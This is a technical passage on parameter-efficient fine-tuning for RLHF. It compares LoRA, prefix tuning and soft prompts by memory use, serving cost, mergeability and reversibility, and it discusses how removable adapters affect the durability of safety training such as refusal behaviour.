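Freezing the base also removes the need for a separate reference model. The policy is the base with the addition switched on, and the reference model is the same base with it switched off, so one 14 GB copy can serve as both. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce et al., 2023) did this with LoRA. It also used one base for both the reward and value models, since the value model starts as a copy of the reward model. The frozen weights then take 28 GB. This setup used about 20 per cent less total memory than LoRA training that loads all four networks separately, without hurting performance.

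Their measurements roughly agree with the arithmetic. PPO with LoRA on Llama 7B, with all four networks loaded, used 68 GB on each of eight GPUs, including 53 GB for the models. Full PPO did not fit, so they scaled up from a smaller model and estimated 220 GB per GPU, with 112 GB for the models and 101 GB for activations. The 112 GB is less than 252 GB because the software divided the master copies and Adam's averages among the eight GPUs. Each GPU then holds 5.5 bytes per trained weight, or about 105 GB once the frozen networks are included. Sun and colleagues also reported that LoRA reduced the number of GPUs they used for PPO from eight to two.

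Santacroce and colleagues went further and built all four networks on one base model, with one output layer for generating text, another for scoring it, and separate adapters for the policy and the value model. The models took only 16 GB per GPU. The spare memory allowed larger batches, which cut the time per sample by 65 per cent. On Llama 7B, GPT-4 rated the results above those of ordinary LoRA training, but it did not do so on a 1.3-billion-weight model.

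Sharing a base model is less straightforward with a prefix than with LoRA. LoRA usually starts with a correction of zero, so switching it off restores the exact policy that training started from. Li and colleagues prove in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that a standard attention head generally has no neutral prefix, meaning one that leaves the head's output unchanged. Switching a prefix off therefore restores the base model, but not quite the policy that training started from.

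### Why a frozen network still needs memory for activations

Backpropagation uses two kinds of stored values. The software computes the gradient for a weight matrix from the vectors that entered the matrix. It passes the gradient back through a non-linear step using the slope of that step, which depends on the values computed for each token. Freezing a matrix means the software no longer has to compute that matrix's gradient, so it doesn't need the input vectors for that purpose, but it still needs the values that determine the slopes.

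Training a prefix, for example, requires the attention weight that each token gives the prefix in every head and layer. It also requires a record of which units were set to zero in the feed-forward layers above. These requirements are the same whether or not the matrices are frozen.

*Make Pre-trained Model Reversible* (Liao, Tan and Monz, 2023) measured memory use when training BERT, a small older language model. Several methods that trained less than 1 per cent of the parameters, including prefix tuning and LoRA, still used more than 75 per cent of full fine-tuning's activation memory. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured memory use when training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with LoRA. Gradients and Adam's averages took less than 1 GB, while activations took up to 64 GB, depending on batch size and text length.

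The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor guide to memory use. Tenison, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces*, compared methods on a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model using questions from five academic subjects:

| Method | Share of parameters trained | Peak memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.45% | 62.7 GB | 57.0% |
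| Prefix tuning | 0.03% | 45.2 GB | 9.2% |
| Soft prompt | 0.003% | 47.4 GB | 14.7% |

The soft prompt had a tenth as many parameters as the prefix but used slightly more memory. The low accuracy of both is weak evidence of how well they can perform, because Tenison and colleagues ran each method once with the software's default settings.

Developers can save memory by discarding some activations and recomputing them during the backward pass, but this makes training slower. If they instead train a small policy to write a text prefix, they don't need to store the large model's activations for a backward pass, because no gradient passes through that model. A policy with 1.5 billion weights needs 24 GB at 16 bytes per weight, plus memory for its own activations. The frozen model needs only the memory for generating text.

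### One copy per behaviour, or one base with many files

Suppose a company wants 100 specialised versions of a 7-billion-weight model. Full training gives it 100 complete models. With the other methods, it stores the base once and adds a file for each version. At two bytes per number, the sizes are:

| Method | File for each version | Total for 100 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 14 GB | 1,400 GB |
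| LoRA, at 1% of the model's size | 140 MB | 28 GB |
| Prefix of 20 positions | 10.5 MB | 15 GB |
| Soft prompt of 20 vectors | 0.16 MB | 14 GB |

Adapter files are small, but many of them together can take up a lot of storage. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes servers that hold thousands of adapters. If each adapter for a large base model is 2 GB, 500 adapters take 1 TB.

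Sharing a base model also makes better use of the GPU. To produce one token, a GPU has to read nearly all the model's weights from memory, so servers batch requests and read the weights once per batch. Requests for 100 separately trained models have to run in separate batches. *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* (Lester and Constant, 2022) explains that each input to the same model can have its own soft prompt, so requests that use different prompts can share a batch.

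LoRA adapters can share a batch too. The server multiplies every token's vector by the base matrix in one operation, then adds each adapter's correction to the tokens that need it. These corrections take time. In *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), raising the number of different adapters in a batch of 256 requests from 8 to 128 increased the time per token from 36 to 80 milliseconds on a 7-billion-weight Mistral model.

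Software support currently favours LoRA. *Scute* (Walker and Baraniuk, 2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, refuse to load other kinds of adapter. The paper's system can serve LoRA and four related methods in one batch, but prefix tuning is not among them. Serving this mix takes 5 to 17 per cent more time per token than serving the same number of LoRA adapters.

When the model runs, a prefix occupies the key-value cache like ordinary text, at about 0.5 MB per position in the 7-billion-weight example, and every new token attends to it. Twenty positions add little to a text of 1,000 tokens. A prefix of 1,024 positions, the longest that Gupta and colleagues tried, would take about 540 MB in this model and more than double the number of positions to attend to for the same text. Requests with the same prefix can share one stored copy, but the model still has to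 compute the extra attention for each request.

### Why LoRA merges into the weights and a prefix does not

A model with a LoRA adapter merged into its weights runs at the speed of the original, as Li and colleagues point out in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*. But the merged model is a full 14 GB copy, and requests for it can no longer share a batch with requests for other adapters.

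Unlike LoRA's correction, a prefix's effect cannot be added to the weights as a matrix, because the share of attention the prefix takes changes with the token. In the simplest case, an attention head processes a single token. Without a prefix, all the attention goes to that token, so the output is a matrix times the token's vector (plus a constant if the layer has biases). Doubling the change in the input then doubles the change in the output, whatever the weights are.

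Now suppose we add a prefix whose value is 0. The token is a single number x, its value is also x, and it scores 0 against its own key and x against the prefix key. The output is x / (1 + eˣ), which is 0 when x is 0, about 0.27 when x is 1 and about 0.24 when x is 2. Without a prefix, a head that gave the first two outputs would have to give about 0.54 for the third, so no choice of its weights can reproduce the prefix's effect.

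The *Categorical Atlas* proves this for standard attention heads in general. The proof covers changes to the head's own weights. It is an open question whether changes elsewhere in the network could imitate a prefix exactly. A developer can always train the weights to imitate the model with its prefix, but this takes another training run and the match is only approximate.

Merging LoRA can also lose information. If the base uses a compressed format with only a few possible values per weight, the merged weights usually fall between those values and have to be rounded or stored in a larger format. Even in BF16, rounding can erase a small correction, as it does with small updates in full training.

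Prefixes and adapters also depend on the exact base model they were trained on. A prefix key attracts attention because it matches the queries that base computes. If the developer releases an updated base, the queries change and the old prefix may do something different. It cannot be used in a model with a different width or number of layers. The developer therefore has to test every file again after an update, and probably retrain many of them. Text prefixes transfer better between models, as the prompts of Deng and colleagues did, because any language model accepts text as input.

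### Undoing the training

Suppose a developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, once by training every weight with PPO and once by training a prefix on a frozen copy. The developer then wants the original model back.

Deleting the prefix file restores the original model bit for bit, because training never changed its weights. The same is true of a LoRA adapter that hasn't been merged into the weights.

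Full-model training leaves no separate part that a developer can delete to undo it. The developer also can't recover the old weights by running the training backwards, because rounding and the optimiser's steps discard information. More training could bring back the old answers on the prompts the developer tests, but it would almost certainly produce different weights, with unknown differences on other prompts. The only way to restore the original model exactly is to keep the old weights. This takes few extra resources, because PPO with a KL penalty already uses a copy of them as the reference model.

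The developer could keep only the old values of the weights that changed. If 20 per cent of the stored values differ after training, those values take 2.8 GB, and marking their positions with one bit per weight takes another 0.9 GB. Merging a LoRA adapter also calls for a backup, because rounding loses some of the original digits and subtracting the adapter may not restore every weight.

### What this means for safety training

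A behaviour stored in a removable part, such as a prefix, lasts only while the operator keeps that part attached. How much this matters depends on who the operator is.

When a company runs the model on its own servers, users can only exchange text with it and cannot detach a prefix, so being able to remove the prefix mostly helps the company. If a safety prefix makes the model refuse harmless medical questions, the company can withdraw it within minutes and return to a model it has already tested.

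If a company publishes a base model with its refusal behaviour in a separate prefix file, anyone who downloads them can run the base model without the prefix. Publishing only a fully trained or merged model avoids this, unless the original base is also public. Behaviour trained into the weights is harder to remove than a prefix, but further training can still weaken it.

An operator may also detach a part for reasons unrelated to safety. Li and colleagues' *LoRazor* system drops a request's adapter partway through the answer and lets the base model finish, which raised the number of requests served per second by up to three times. Accuracy on mathematics, coding, medicine and science fell by a relative 3 per cent or so on average. They did not test refusals or other safety behaviour. An operator could not tell from task accuracy alone whether an adapter trained for safety has most of its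 effect in the first few tokens, where a refusal usually begins, or is needed late in a long answer.

Converting an adapter to another format carries a similar risk. Walker and Baraniuk converted non-LoRA adapters to LoRA so that ordinary servers could run them. One conversion kept its accuracy in mathematics when they fitted it on the customer's data but lost it when they fitted it on generic text. A safety behaviour could disappear in the same way if the conversion data contained no requests that call for it.

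### Who can use each method

| Access to the model | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Text in, text out | Written prompts, or a small trained policy that writes a text prefix |
| Token probabilities as well | A small policy whose probabilities the software combines with the model's |
| A provider's training service | Whatever the provider offers, often an adapter that stays on its servers |
| The weights and one or a few GPUs | Soft prompts, prefixes and LoRA |
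| The weights and a larger set of GPUs | All of these, and full training with PPO |

Many capable models are public, so people outside large companies can now get the weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux* notes that one person can fine-tune LLaMA-7B on a single consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory. That figure is for fine-tuning in general. Reinforcement learning takes more time, and often more memory, even when the trained part is tiny, because it also has to generate the answers it learns from.

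The provider can replace the base model, stop supporting a type of adapter or change how it serves one, and a customer without the weights may notice only because the answers change. A customer who trained a small policy to write text prefixes keeps that policy, but has to check that its prefixes still help the new model.
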